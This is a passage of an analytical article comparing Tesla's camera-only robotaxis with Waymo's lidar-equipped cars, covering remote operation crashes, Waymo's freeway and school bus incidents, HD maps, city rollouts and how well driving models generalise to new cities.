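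If the multi-sensor car misjudges the cloud, its radar can still detect the lorry from outside. But the software has to act on the echo, and a radar with poor vertical resolution can fail to distinguish a stopped lorry from a sign above the road. A car that braked for every such echo would brake constantly. Radar might also miss a person standing beside the lorry. So the multi-sensor car should also slow down or stop before the cloud, but it is less likely to crash if it fails to.

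A robotaxi's usual way of stopping may not be suitable in dust either. Arizona's transport department advises drivers in a dust storm to pull completely off the road and switch off all their lights, including the hazard lights, because drivers behind may follow the lights. A robotaxi that stopped in its lane inside the cloud would be an obstacle for the next driver.

### What a supervising driver hides

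Tesla's customers use supervised FSD on almost every kind of road, but this doesn't show that the system has an unlimited domain, because the human driver supplies the fallback. If dust covers the road, the driver decides that the car has reached its limits and brings it to a safe stop. Supervised driving hardly tests whether the car could do either by itself.

A supervised crash record can't establish how safe a system would be without a driver, because it depends on two unknown numbers: how often the system makes a dangerous mistake and how often the driver catches it. Suppose one system makes such a mistake every 50,000 miles and drivers catch 99% of them. Another makes one every million miles, but its drivers have come to trust it and catch only 80%. Both crash once every 5 million supervised miles. Without a driver, the first would crash 20 times as often as the second.

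Waymo made a broader version of this argument in August 2026, in a list of ten lessons by Srikanth Thirumalai. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* quotes one of them: "Simply improving a driver-assist system (L2) for full autonomy is a false summit." Thirumalai argues that Level 4 requires a system built for the purpose, tested on closed courses and then improved by driving with nobody in the car. In his view, billions of simulated miles and millions of supervised ones cannot replace that last stage.

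Waymo also puts specialists behind the wheel when it enters a city, so Thirumalai can't mean that supervised driving is useless. The argument is convincing about the fallback, which a car only fully uses when nobody is there to take over. The claim that a driver-assistance system can never grow into a driverless one is much weaker, because it comes from Tesla's main competitor and Tesla has already started removing safety monitors from its cars. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post highly critical of the company, says that the removals began on 22 January and that Tesla's driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September. Crash records are needed to judge how safe those miles were.

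Tesla argues that its driver assistance can develop into a taxi service because the two products share technology, so training on difficult examples from customers' cars, a process Karpathy described in 2019, can improve the taxis too. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* describes Robotaxi as a service built on Full Self-Driving. When a customer takes over, Tesla can simulate what the car would have done without the driver. The company also used supervised rides to prepare the rest of the service. Tesevo, an accessories seller relaying a post by Tesla's AI account, says this included the app, the allocation of cars to riders, the control centre and remote assistance.

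Studying driver takeovers is a sensible way to find driving errors, but it is less good at finding those that no driver noticed. Drivers also take over because they are nervous or in a hurry, so a takeover doesn't always indicate an error. Most importantly, this method gives the system little practice in reaching a minimal risk condition, so Tesla has to test that separately.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

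A car that stops safely may still need help to start again. J3016 distinguishes remote assistance, in which a distant human gives the car information or advice, from remote driving, in which the human steers, brakes and accelerates.

Waymo relies on human assistants to advise its cars. In a passage quoted by The Autopian, the company says its staff can tell a car that a lane is closed, ask it to use a particular lane or propose a path. The car's software evaluates the suggestion and remains in control. xnx's forum thread *Advice, not control* (2026), about a Waymo post of the same name, cites an average of 70 assistants on duty and about 4 million miles of driving a week. If the cars average 25 miles an hour, roughly 950 are moving at any moment, or about 14 per assistant, which is too many for one person to drive.

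Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. The company told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that a specially trained agent can prompt a stuck car to move at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at fixed angles, to get out of a traffic lane. Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

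Tesla told regulators that its remote operators may drive a car at under 10 miles an hour to reposition it or recover it from a difficult spot, according to Self Driving Cars 360. A low limit makes sense because video takes time to reach the operator and commands take time to return to the car. If the total delay were a quarter of a second, a car would move about a metre at 10 miles an hour before a correction took effect, and 5 metres at 45. Tesla's operators also have no lidar measurements, so they have to judge distance from camera images.

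Electrek's report describes three Tesla crashes in which a remote human was driving. Companies must report crashes of automated cars to NHTSA under its Standing General Order (SGO), but Tesla kept the descriptions of its crashes secret until May 2026.

| Date and place | What happened | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The operator turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph |
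| January 2026, Austin | The operator drove into a temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | While leaving a dead-end road, the car went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump | 2 mph |

NHTSA's records support these accounts. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* quotes the July 2025 description, in which the car went "up the curb and made contact with a metal fence" under remote control. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of the January record, gives the same speed and states that the teleoperator took over once the automated system had stopped. The Houston record, also copied by Platform Aeronaut, is less direct. In it, Tesla describes the car as "supported remotely" and calls the person a remote assistance operator, but also writes that the operator "made contact" with the stump, which fits remote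 driving better than advice. The January and Houston records list no injuries.

Motorhead found five such crashes in the NHTSA data by late November, three of them since 22 January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over, and the description of the fifth gives no reason for the takeover. Tesla reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five, and in two it did not mark a remote operator in the driver field. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) point out in *Rise of the machines*, a study of Level 4 crashes, that NHTSA's category for remote operators does not separate driving from assistance, so even when the field is completed correctly, anyone counting these crashes has to read the descriptions.

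Motorhead found no case of a person driving remotely at the time of the crash in more than 2,700 Waymo and Zoox reports since 2021. That reflects a real difference in practice, but it doesn't show which company's cars are safer. Tesla does not publish how often its operators drive, so a crash rate cannot be calculated from the five crashes. Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision adds no evidence about safety, because trips without a collision don't produce crash reports.

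A car that stops safely by itself has performed its own fallback, even if a human then drives it out of trouble, so the crashes don't show that Tesla's taxis fall short of Level 4. They would if the cars had needed a remote human to react in time to prevent a crash. The crashes do show that the software gets stuck in places its declared domain includes, such as the dead-end road in Houston, a city where Tesla had opened only the month before. The software may get stuck more often in an unfamiliar city, which would leave more of the driving to people who see the road through a screen.

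### Waymo's cars on closed freeways

Waymo's recent trouble on freeways is a different kind of domain failure, and it involved cars with lidar, radar and cameras. Freeways are in the company's declared domain, but its cars should not enter sections that road crews have closed. They did so at least 13 times in the spring of 2026, six times in Phoenix in April and seven times in San Francisco in May, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

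Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May and then recalled nearly 4,000 cars. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that the cars had driven past ramp closure signs and into active work zones. NHTSA said this could happen because the system might fail to detect the signs or might prioritize avoiding other hazards. Waymo had no permanent fix when it filed the recall, according to WIRED's *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They'll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones*, so it kept its cars off freeways while it worked on one.

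The problem recurred after the cars returned to freeways. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a car tried to pass the highway patrol on Interstate 280 in the city. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety", based on repeated entries into zones where people were working.

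The DMV's ban on Waymo's freeway driving dates from 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department found the hazard had persisted despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the deficiencies. Waymo stopped freeway rides elsewhere by choice, since California's order does not apply in Phoenix, Miami or Austin. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) notes that this was the second freeway halt of the year.

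Measuring distance more accurately would have done little to prevent these entries. A closed freeway can be wide, smooth and nearly empty, which makes it geometrically easy to drive on. The car has to work out from signs, cones and police vehicles that it shouldn't be there. Lidar can detect a cone or the shape of a sign, but cameras have to read the words, and learned models have to interpret the whole arrangement. NHTSA's second cause concerns how the planning software chooses between hazards. Lidar may have helped the cars avoid workers and machinery once they were inside, but the public accounts don't show whether it did.

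These failures also show that a company can meet unfamiliar conditions without leaving a city it knows well, by adding a type of road, a season or a later hour to its domain. Phoenix and San Francisco are among Waymo's oldest markets, and its cars had driven tens of millions of miles there, but the freeways were new. Teoh and colleagues left freeways out of their comparison with human drivers because Waymo had no driverless miles on them up to the end of 2024, and riders only gained access in 2025.

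Tesla's lack of similar incidents is weak evidence about how well its cameras work. Electrek noted in July that Tesla's robotaxis had not yet driven higher-speed routes without a supervisor in the car, even though Tesla's declared domain includes freeways. Once they do, they will have to interpret the same signs and cones with fewer kinds of sensor.

Remote instructions may help cars avoid closures. Waymo says in its filing that when one car meets an unplanned closure, the company can quickly route the rest of the fleet away, though on 5 November three cars entered the same closure. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes new state rules that let emergency officials send an electronic geofence to an operator, which must direct its cars out of the area within two minutes. A car doing 65 miles an hour covers more than two miles in that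 time, so one that is already close to the closure still has to recognise it unaided.

Under Tesla's plan, officials can phone the company with the coordinates of a closure. The company then blocks off the area within 1,000 feet for about an hour, unless the caller asks for longer. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers 1,000 feet in about ten seconds, and freeway work zones can run for miles.

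## What is different in a new city, and what a map supplies

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeways even around Phoenix and San Francisco, where the company has operated for years. A new city brings more surprises at once because it can differ from familiar cities in appearance, geometry, rules, road users' habits and weather. Distance measurements help a lot with some of these differences and very little with others.

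### Five ways a place can be new

Hundreds of mannequins stand outside the shops in the Fashion District of Los Angeles. Waymo (2020) pointed out in a post about mapping cities that software could mistake them for pedestrians waiting to cross. Lidar would locate the mannequins accurately, but they would still be shaped like people. A car that treats them all as people will only be slow. It would be more dangerous if a network that had learned to ignore mannequins also ignored a shopper standing among them.

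Measuring distance directly, as lidar does, helps most with unfamiliar geometry, such as hills. Judging a car's distance from where its tyres meet the road works only if the road is flat. Suppose the road ahead climbs at 2% and a parked car is 50 metres up the slope. With a camera 1.5 metres above the road and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the tyres appear 20 pixels below the horizon, instead of 60 on a flat road. Software that assumed a flat road would put the car 150 metres away. On a 3% climb, the tyres would be level with the horizon and the method would give no answer. Lidar would measure 50 metres on either slope. A trained camera network also uses other clues, such as the car's apparent size, so it would usually do better than the flat-road method.

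No sensor can detect a local speed limit that isn't posted. San Francisco, for example, has Safety Zones, where passengers get on and off buses and streetcars. When a bus has stopped near one, other drivers may not pass it at more than 10 miles an hour, unless a sign gives a different limit.

Local driving habits are harder to write down than traffic rules. For example, where drivers wait before turning varies from one junction to the next (Waymo, 2021). Waymo's software adjusts the car's waiting point using past driving on the same road. Lidar and radar can show a little sooner than cameras that another car has begun to move, but predicting what its driver will do next takes a learned model.

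Flooding is a weather problem that a robotaxi can mishandle even when it has the distance information it needs. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. A stored map of the road surface could have helped it judge the depth. Water lies level, so if the road at the water's edge is 40 centimetres higher than at the bottom of the dip, the water at the bottom is 40 centimetres deep. The recall report does not mention any such calculation. That day, Waymo began applying an interim remedy that used weather limits and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads likely to flood.

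Most new cities differ from earlier ones in several ways at once. Before Waymo's planned arrival in Baltimore, The Baltimore Banner listed potholes, narrow old streets, snow and ice among the likely difficulties.

### A stopped school bus

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off, and Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and wait. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but then drove on. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, says that Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools documented six. In one Austin case, the car started moving again while a student was crossing the street.

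The cars had detected the buses and had the right distance to them, but misjudged what the buses were doing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a feature that stops Waymo's cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September, Waymo released an update that changed how its software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could wrongly determine that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus and should move out of the way.

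Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The company believed the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. But *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo had said its software was updated. The district wanted Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times.

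A later incident had a different cause, a remote assistant's error. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street. The software prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car, which had been right to stop, drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

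On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after the software fix was in place. That is weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks, while the period after the fix could be as long as a year. Waymo's weekly mileage also roughly doubled between October 2025 and June 2026. A fix that made violations several times rarer could still leave most of them in the later period, though this one clearly did not end them. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

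The release with the original fault went to Waymo's whole driverless fleet, so being new to Austin did not cause the fault. Austin may stand out partly because its buses can record violations. The bus in the January incident had cameras on its stop arms, and many violations could go unreported in a city without such cameras. The case does not favour camera-only or lidar-equipped cars. Lidar can detect the shape of an extended arm, but only a camera can detect the flashing red lights, and both types of car must then interpret what the lights and arm require.

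### How an HD map works

An HD map can record some of what is new about a city before a driverless car arrives. Waymo makes one for every place it serves.

To map a city, Waymo first has staff manually drive sensor-equipped cars down each street while lidar builds a three-dimensional picture. It then turns that picture into a map that includes speed limits, lane lines, the positions of traffic lights and local rules such as San Francisco's Safety Zones. Many shops have roller shutters and a dropped kerb that look like a driveway, so the map also marks which ones cars come out of. Waymo tests the finished map before sending it to the fleet.

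To use the map, the car has to find its own position on it. Satellite positioning can be several metres off between tall buildings and doesn't work in tunnels, so the software starts from a rough estimate and corrects it by comparing what the sensors measure with what the map contains. Suppose the map puts a signpost 40 metres ahead of the estimated position and 6 metres to the right, but lidar measures it 38.8 metres ahead and 6.3 metres to the right. The car must be 1.2 metres further forward than estimated, and probably 0.3 metres further left. The sideways part is uncertain because turning the car by about 0.4 degrees would shift the post by nearly the same amount. Using many landmarks at different distances removes the doubt. In general, the software looks for the rotation R and the shift t that minimise

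Σ |R·p + t − m|²,

where p is each point that the sensors measure and m is the matching point on the map.

Cameras can also locate a car on a map. With the same lens, a quarter-pixel error shifts the measured position of a post 40 metres away by only 5 millimetres sideways. But it changes the estimated distance to the post by about 2 metres when two cameras 10 centimetres apart measure it, so a camera system has to rely mainly on the directions to several landmarks. A camera-only car could therefore use an HD map. Tesla's decision not to use one is separate from its decision not to use lidar, although people often treat them as the same decision.

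The last step is keeping the map current. Waymo's cars compare live sensor data with the map as they drive. When a car finds a change, it can choose another route and automatically share the change with the operations centre and the other cars. Waymo has automated most of this process, but its mapping team checks some changes.

It is difficult to decide how quickly to trust a car's report of a road change. A Waymo job advert describes weighing newer, less validated data against more credible sources. Suppose one in 1,000 passes along a stretch of road meets a new closure, and a car reports 95% of real closures but also reports a false one every 2,000 passes. A single report is then correct only about two times in three. If a second car reports the same closure and its errors are independent, the chance that the closure is real rises above 99.9%. Acting on the first report will sometimes send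 the fleet on a needless detour, but if the closure is real, waiting for a second report means another car drives up to it with an old map.

### What the map does in advance

A car without an HD map has to work out a junction's layout in the few seconds it takes to approach, perhaps with a lorry blocking its view. A car with a map already has the layout, so it can use that time and its computing power on whatever is moving.

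The map can also supply facts that are hard to get from the car's sensors. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on a side street that might cut across the car's path. The stop sign faces the side street, so the Waymo's cameras may capture only the back of it or miss it entirely. If the other driver is 30 metres from the sign at 40 miles an hour, stopping in time would take braking of more than 5 metres per second squared, which is harder than most people brake for a sign. A car whose map includes the sign can predict early that the driver probably won't stop. The map would be much less useful here without a good estimate of the other vehicle's speed and position from the sensors.

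A map can greatly help a driving system adapt to a new place. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) used a lane map and basic traffic data to adapt a planner from Boston to Singapore, raising its success rate in simulation from 42% to over 90%.

### Whether mapped cars break when the world changes

Musk objects that a mapped car fails when the road changes. That is a real risk if the car trusts the map over its sensors, and how serious it is depends on how often the map is wrong and what the car does when it is.

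Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake per million miles with a correct map, 3 with no map at all, and 50 where the map is wrong and the car believes it. If a share s of its miles is on roads that have changed, its overall rate is

1·(1 − s) + 50·s = 1 + 49s.

The map is worth having as long as this is below 3, which means s is below about 4%. If the car notices the mismatch, slows down and relies on its sensors, its rate on changed roads might be 5, and the map would be worth having even if nearly half the miles were on changed roads. These figures are invented, but they show that the map's value depends heavily on how the car responds to a mismatch.

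According to Waymo's 2020 post, the map complements what the car senses, like memory, and the perception system can recognise a closure or construction zone missing from the map and adjust in real time.

The freeway incidents of 2026 show that this does not always work. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the roadworks that Waymo's cars entered in Phoenix had been scheduled before the cars set off. In the Bay Area, the cars drove between the cones into closed lanes. The routes or maps evidently still treated these lanes as open, which is close to what Musk predicted.

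But according to the recall report, the fault was in the driving software, not the map. A car with only an ordinary navigation map would also have followed its route up the ramp and had to interpret the same signs and cones. Waymo's remedy combined new software, which recognised construction zones better and slowed the car when it might be in one, with new procedures meant to identify planned works before the cars reached them. All the affected cars had the software by 29 June, more than four months before the new entries in November.

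One clear advantage of a map is that a company can edit it when the world changes. After the April flood, Waymo could keep its whole fleet off risky roads within hours, without retraining anything. A company without an HD map can also block roads, as Tesla does when officials report a closure, but it is much harder to correct what a neural network has learned about a particular junction.

### How Waymo opens a city

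Once Waymo has mapped a city, it moves from supervised driving to driverless trips for employees and then to public rides. According to its *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), Waymo compares the system's driving in each new city with a proven baseline, then adjusts the system to local peculiarities where necessary. It says these peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city".

Contrary Research's *Cameras Versus Lidar in Austin* (2025), from a venture capital firm, says mapping can take months for each city. Waymo gives few dates for the mapping and supervised stages, but its San Diego launch gives a rough total. In November 2025, Waymo announced that mapping and testing would soon begin there, according to eWeek's *Waymo Coming to Detroit, San Diego, and Las Vegas*. The first public riders followed about ten months later, in September 2026. Waymo announced Detroit at the same time as San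 Diego, but Detroit, which has hard winters, was not among the 14 cities open in September 2026.

Waymo's posts give clearer dates for the later stages.

| City | Driverless, no public riders | Invited riders | Open to everyone | Invited to open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlando | Late 2025 | 24 February 2026 | 15 April | 7 weeks |
| Dallas | Late 2025 | 24 February 2026 | 4 August | 23 weeks |
| Houston | Late 2025 | 24 February 2026 | 20 August | 25 weeks |
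| San Antonio | Late 2025 | 24 February 2026 | 14 October | 33 weeks |
| Nashville | Date not given | 7 April 2026 | 25 June | 11 weeks |
| San Diego, Tampa | Summer 2026 | September 2026 | 14 October | 6 weeks or less |

The three Texan cities took the longest, and Waymo suspended service in all three in May because of flooding. The suspensions may explain part of the delay, though demand and the supply of cars probably matter too. Driverless testing from late 2025 to February lasted only about three months, and in San Diego and Tampa it lasted at most about two and a half.

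Waymo keeps adding roads and areas after it opens a city to the public. When Dallas opened to everyone in August, Waymo was about to start driverless tests on the city's freeways, which it called the last step before offering freeway rides. In late October, Waymo says, it added nearly 250 square miles across five cities in about a week. Each addition is a small new location, and it gets less public attention than a new city.

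None of these stages can prove that a car is safe in the new city. Suppose 50 test cars each drive 100 miles a day for 90 days, or 450,000 miles, without a dangerous mistake. The usual statistical rule is to divide the miles by three, which shows with 95% confidence that such mistakes happen less than once in 150,000 miles. Local testing will therefore find a junction that the software always gets wrong, but it won't find the rare failures that determine whether a robotaxi is safer than a person. An operator has to rely on its experience elsewhere for those.

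### How Tesla opens a city

Tesla says much less about its preparation. According to Contrary Research, Tesla claims its software can drive anywhere using live camera images, without pre-mapped data. That claim is about HD maps, and the cars may still use simpler ones. The lane-finding network that Tesla's engineers presented in 2022 took in a coarse road map along with camera images, with hints such as the number of lanes. It is unclear whether Tesla's staff also drive the routes of a new service area beforehand to collect data.

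Austin is the only city where the public stages of Tesla's rollout are reasonably clear. The geofence there covered about 245 square miles by late 2025, according to Miller. Tesla began removing its passenger-seat safety monitors in January 2026, seven months after the service opened. By December it was operating in seven more cities in Texas and Florida, so it cannot have used monitors for seven months in every one of them before going driverless. Its first Houston service area was about a tenth of the size Austin's had reached, which limits the situations the cars encounter but also suggests that Tesla was cautious.

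Tesla has one form of preparation that Waymo lacks, because its customers already use supervised FSD in a city before the taxi service opens there. In a hypothetical city, 10,000 customers each driving 20 miles a day with the system on would cover 200,000 miles daily and pass the test fleet's 450,000 miles in less than three days. Each customer mile is less useful than a specialist's, since customers are not looking for faults and Tesla does not keep all the video, but customers drive a great many miles and cover the whole city.

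### Thin safeguards or fast launches

The fourth premise of the argument against camera-only cars is that the safeguards that might catch an error are weaker in a new place. This is plausible for Tesla, but most of these safeguards don't depend on the sensors, so the cameras are not necessarily the cause. Either company can send specialists to drive a city for months, encode its local rules, keep its cars off flooded roads and train its remote assistants better. A company with lidar would also be less safe if it rushed these steps, and the school bus incident in Austin showed that even a careful company's safeguards can fail.

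Tesla's lack of an HD map is not in itself a reason to expect its cars to become less safe when they move to a new city, because Tesla doesn't use one in Austin either. Whatever safety it loses by having no map, it loses in both places. Waymo has a map in both places. There would be some reason to expect a drop in safety if Tesla's network had in effect memorised Austin, because it would then have something like a map there and nothing like it in a new city. Nobody outside Tesla can tell whether the network has done this.

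An HD map helps a camera-only car more than one with lidar, because it can supply distances that cameras must otherwise infer. On the 2% slope, a camera-only car with a map of the road's height could work out from the same 20 pixels that the parked car was 50 metres away. Käppeler and colleagues found a similar benefit when they gave lidar maps from earlier drives to a camera-only detector. On an unmapped street, a multi-sensor car can still measure distance directly, but a camera-only car has to infer it without a map's help.

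So the premise is true of any company that launches quickly, whatever its sensors, and a quick launch puts a camera-only car at greater risk than a multi-sensor one. Tesla could reduce that risk by mapping each city with a few lidar-equipped cars, without adding lidar to its taxis. It has instead bet that video from its customers' cars in thousands of towns will make every city familiar to its taxis.

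## Whether wider training data can make up for fewer sensors

Training on customer video is also Tesla's best reply to the second premise, that learned models make more errors in unfamiliar scenes. Tesla can accept that premise and still argue that its cars will encounter such scenes less often. Its customers have driven billions of miles, while Waymo's 271 million driverless miles come from about a dozen cities.

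### Distribution shift and the long tail

Distribution shift, the mismatch between a model's training data and the conditions it drives in, takes two forms. Some situations may be missing from the training data, such as streetcars for a model trained only in cities without them. Others may be too rare for the model to learn much about them, such as snow in footage from Texas.

The long tail is the large number of situations that are each very rare but together come up all the time for a fleet, such as a mattress falling off a van or a horse on a motorway.

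The Good–Turing estimate measures how much of the tail of rare events a driving log has missed. If a log holds N events and N₁ of them are of a kind seen only once, the chance that the next event is of an unseen kind is about N₁/N. With 200 such events in a log of 1,000,000, the chance is about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. To see why, suppose we remove one event from the log at random. Its kind will be missing from the rest only if it was one of the 200, and the next event is about as likely to be new to the log as the removed event is to be new to the rest.

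More data lowers the estimated chance of meeting something new, but slowly if many kinds of event are rare. In many collections, such as the words in a library, the number of different kinds, K, grows roughly as K = c·Nᵃ, where N is the number of items, c is a constant and a is between 0 and 1. The chance that the next item is a new kind is the slope of that curve, a·c·Nᵃ⁻¹. With 100 times as much data, that chance falls by a factor of 10 if a is 0.5, but only by a factor of 2.5 if a is 0.8. Nobody has published a value of a for road events, but 100 times as much data is unlikely to make surprises 100 times rarer.

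The estimate also depends on how finely engineers sort events. Hardly any events count as new when the categories are as broad as "pedestrian in the road", but nearly all do when they are as narrow as "man in a green coat carrying a ladder past a bus".

### When the mix of events changes

Good–Turing assumes that the next event comes from the same mix as the log, which is false once the car moves to a new city. Let pₖ be the share of events at home that are of kind k, and qₖ the share in the new city. Good–Turing estimates the sum of pₖ over the kinds missing from the log. The chance that the next event in the new city is one of those kinds is the sum of qₖ over them, and the home log contains no information about qₖ.

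Suppose the home city has no streetcars, but one event in 1,000 in the new city involves one. The chance of meeting an unseen kind of event there is then at least 0.1%, five times the estimate, and no amount of extra driving at home would reveal this. Suppose also that the log contains five events with blowing snow, and that snow appears in one event in 1,000 in the new city. The Good–Turing estimate excludes snow because it is already in the log, but the model has learned from only five examples and snow is now 200 times as common.

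Tesla can avoid much of this problem because its customers drive in the new city before the taxis arrive. It could run the calculation on footage from Denver alone, and the result would hold for Denver if the footage were a fair sample. The sample probably isn't quite fair, because Tesla doesn't keep all the video and its engineers search for examples of situations they already know the system handles badly. The log may therefore miss events that nobody thought to look for.

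### What breadth has to achieve

Let s be the share of scenes in a new city that are unfamiliar to a model, f its error rate in familiar scenes and u its error rate in unfamiliar ones. Compared with a city the model knows, the new city adds

s · (u − f)

errors per scene. Wider training data reduces s, and a second sensor should reduce u − f. So the two approaches work on different parts of the same product.

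In an invented example, a camera-only car makes 1 error per million familiar scenes and 21 per million unfamiliar ones, while a multi-sensor car makes 1 and 6. If 2% of the new city's scenes are unfamiliar to the camera-only car and 10% are unfamiliar to the multi-sensor car, the move adds 0.4 errors per million scenes for the first and 0.5 for the second. The camera-only car loses less safety even though its error rate in unfamiliar scenes is much higher. If 5% of the scenes were unfamiliar to it, the move would add 1.0 errors per million, twice the multi-sensor car's increase.

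Only the companies' own logs could give s for Tesla or Waymo. Published experiments give some idea of u − f.

### Driving models in cities they have not seen

The usual nuScenes test can't measure whether wider training data makes up for fewer sensors in new locations, because its training and test data come from the same two cities, Boston and Singapore (*CityGen*, 2026). Testing a model on a different dataset doesn't always solve this problem. *SimWAM* (2026) describes a single-camera planner that was trained on NAVSIM and, without retraining, did about as well on nuScenes as other single-camera planners, but both datasets include Boston and Singapore.

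*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a cleaner test. The researchers trained SparseDrive, a camera-based planner, on Boston alone and ran it on recordings from three districts of Singapore. The average gap between its planned path and the human driver's grew from 0.61 metres in Boston to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in Singapore. Its collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%, but the Boston rate rests on very few collisions, so the path error is the more reliable measure. When the researchers let the model adjust itself to the new images as it ran, it recovered between 10% and 36% of the lost path accuracy. *RoCA* (2025) gives a collision rate of 0.114% for the same planner on the same move from Boston to Singapore, so the size of the loss also depends on how researchers train and score the model.

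Wang and colleagues tested a planner trained in Boston on simulated trips in Singapore, and it succeeded in 42% of them. The simulator gave the planner the positions of lanes and vehicles, so lidar could not have helped it. The planner left the road in 36% of the trips and hit another vehicle in about 4%. Singapore drives on the left, so moving there from Boston is harder than moving between any two American cities. A planner that learned by imitation from the same number of Singapore scenes succeeded only 55% of the time, so the change of city accounts for about 13 points of the shortfall and the rest comes from a weak planner. Extra simulated practice in Boston helped a little in Singapore, but much less than practice on Singapore's own map, so more miles in one place are a poor substitute for miles elsewhere.

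*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) trained three policies in Town 2 of the CARLA driving simulator and tested them there and in four towns they had never driven in. The policies received an overhead picture of the scene and a front camera image. The table gives the share of routes they completed.

| Policy | Town 2 (training) | Town 1 | Town 3 | Town 4 | Town 5 | Average of new towns |
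|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-PPO | 40% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 7% | 14.3% |
| VLM-RL | 40% | 3% | 7% | 17% | 0% | 6.8% |
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 3% | 10% | 7% | 3% | 5.8% |

The policy with the best score at home had the worst average elsewhere. That ranking is uncertain because 14.3% and 5.8% are only 17 and 7 completed routes out of 120, from ten routes in each town and three training runs. But the policies clearly did much worse in the new towns. DriveVLM-RL had the mildest collisions there, at about 5 kilometres an hour on average, compared with about 11 for the other two. The training data came from one small town, which is about as narrow as training data can get, so the experiment shows what happens without wider data but can't show how much wider data would help.

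*Dash2Sim* (2026) comes closer to Tesla's claim. It reconstructed road works in 17 cities from dashcam videos and used the reconstructions to train a planner to predict the human driver's path. Training on Los Angeles alone cut the planner's average error from 1.390 to 0.943 metres and improved predictions in 15 of the other 16 cities. Training on ten cities cut the error to 0.824 metres, and adding more cities made little further difference.

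This partly supports Tesla, because what the model learned from one city's road works mostly carried over to others. But data from the first city cut the error by 0.45 metres, and the next nine cities together cut it by only another 0.12. If other situations follow the same pattern, a company with data from a dozen varied cities already has much of the benefit, and Tesla's thousands of towns add less than would be expected from their number. A larger model might keep improving with data from more cities.

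### Cameras and lidar in places new to both

*Cross-modal Learning for Domain Adaptation in 3D Semantic Segmentation* (2021) offers the most direct comparison of cameras and lidar. The task is to label every lidar point as vehicle, road, vegetation and so on. One network used the front camera's image and another used the lidar point cloud, and the researchers also averaged the two networks' predictions. The score for each category is the overlap measure that the OpenOccupancy test uses, counted in points instead of volume. In each cell of the table, the first score is for a network trained on data from the place or conditions of the test, and the second is for one trained on data from a different place or different conditions.

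| Change | Camera | Lidar | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States to Singapore | 75.4 → 58.4 | 76.0 → 62.8 | 79.6 → 68.2 |
| Day to night | 61.5 → 47.8 | 69.8 → 68.8 | 69.2 → 63.3 |
| One set of sensors to another | 59.3 → 34.2 | 71.9 → 35.9 | 73.6 → 40.4 |

The camera network lost 17 points when moved to Singapore, and the multi-sensor network lost 11.5. If errors on the road followed these scores, a camera-only car could match a multi-sensor car's loss by encountering about a third fewer unfamiliar scenes. At night, it would have to encounter fewer than half as many. Training on Tesla's customer data might well achieve either reduction.

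However, the comparison favors cameras, because the camera network only had to label points whose positions the lidar had already measured. A camera-only car would also have to estimate those positions, and the test doesn't count any errors in those estimates. The scores also weight every point equally, though safety often depends on a few points on a pedestrian.

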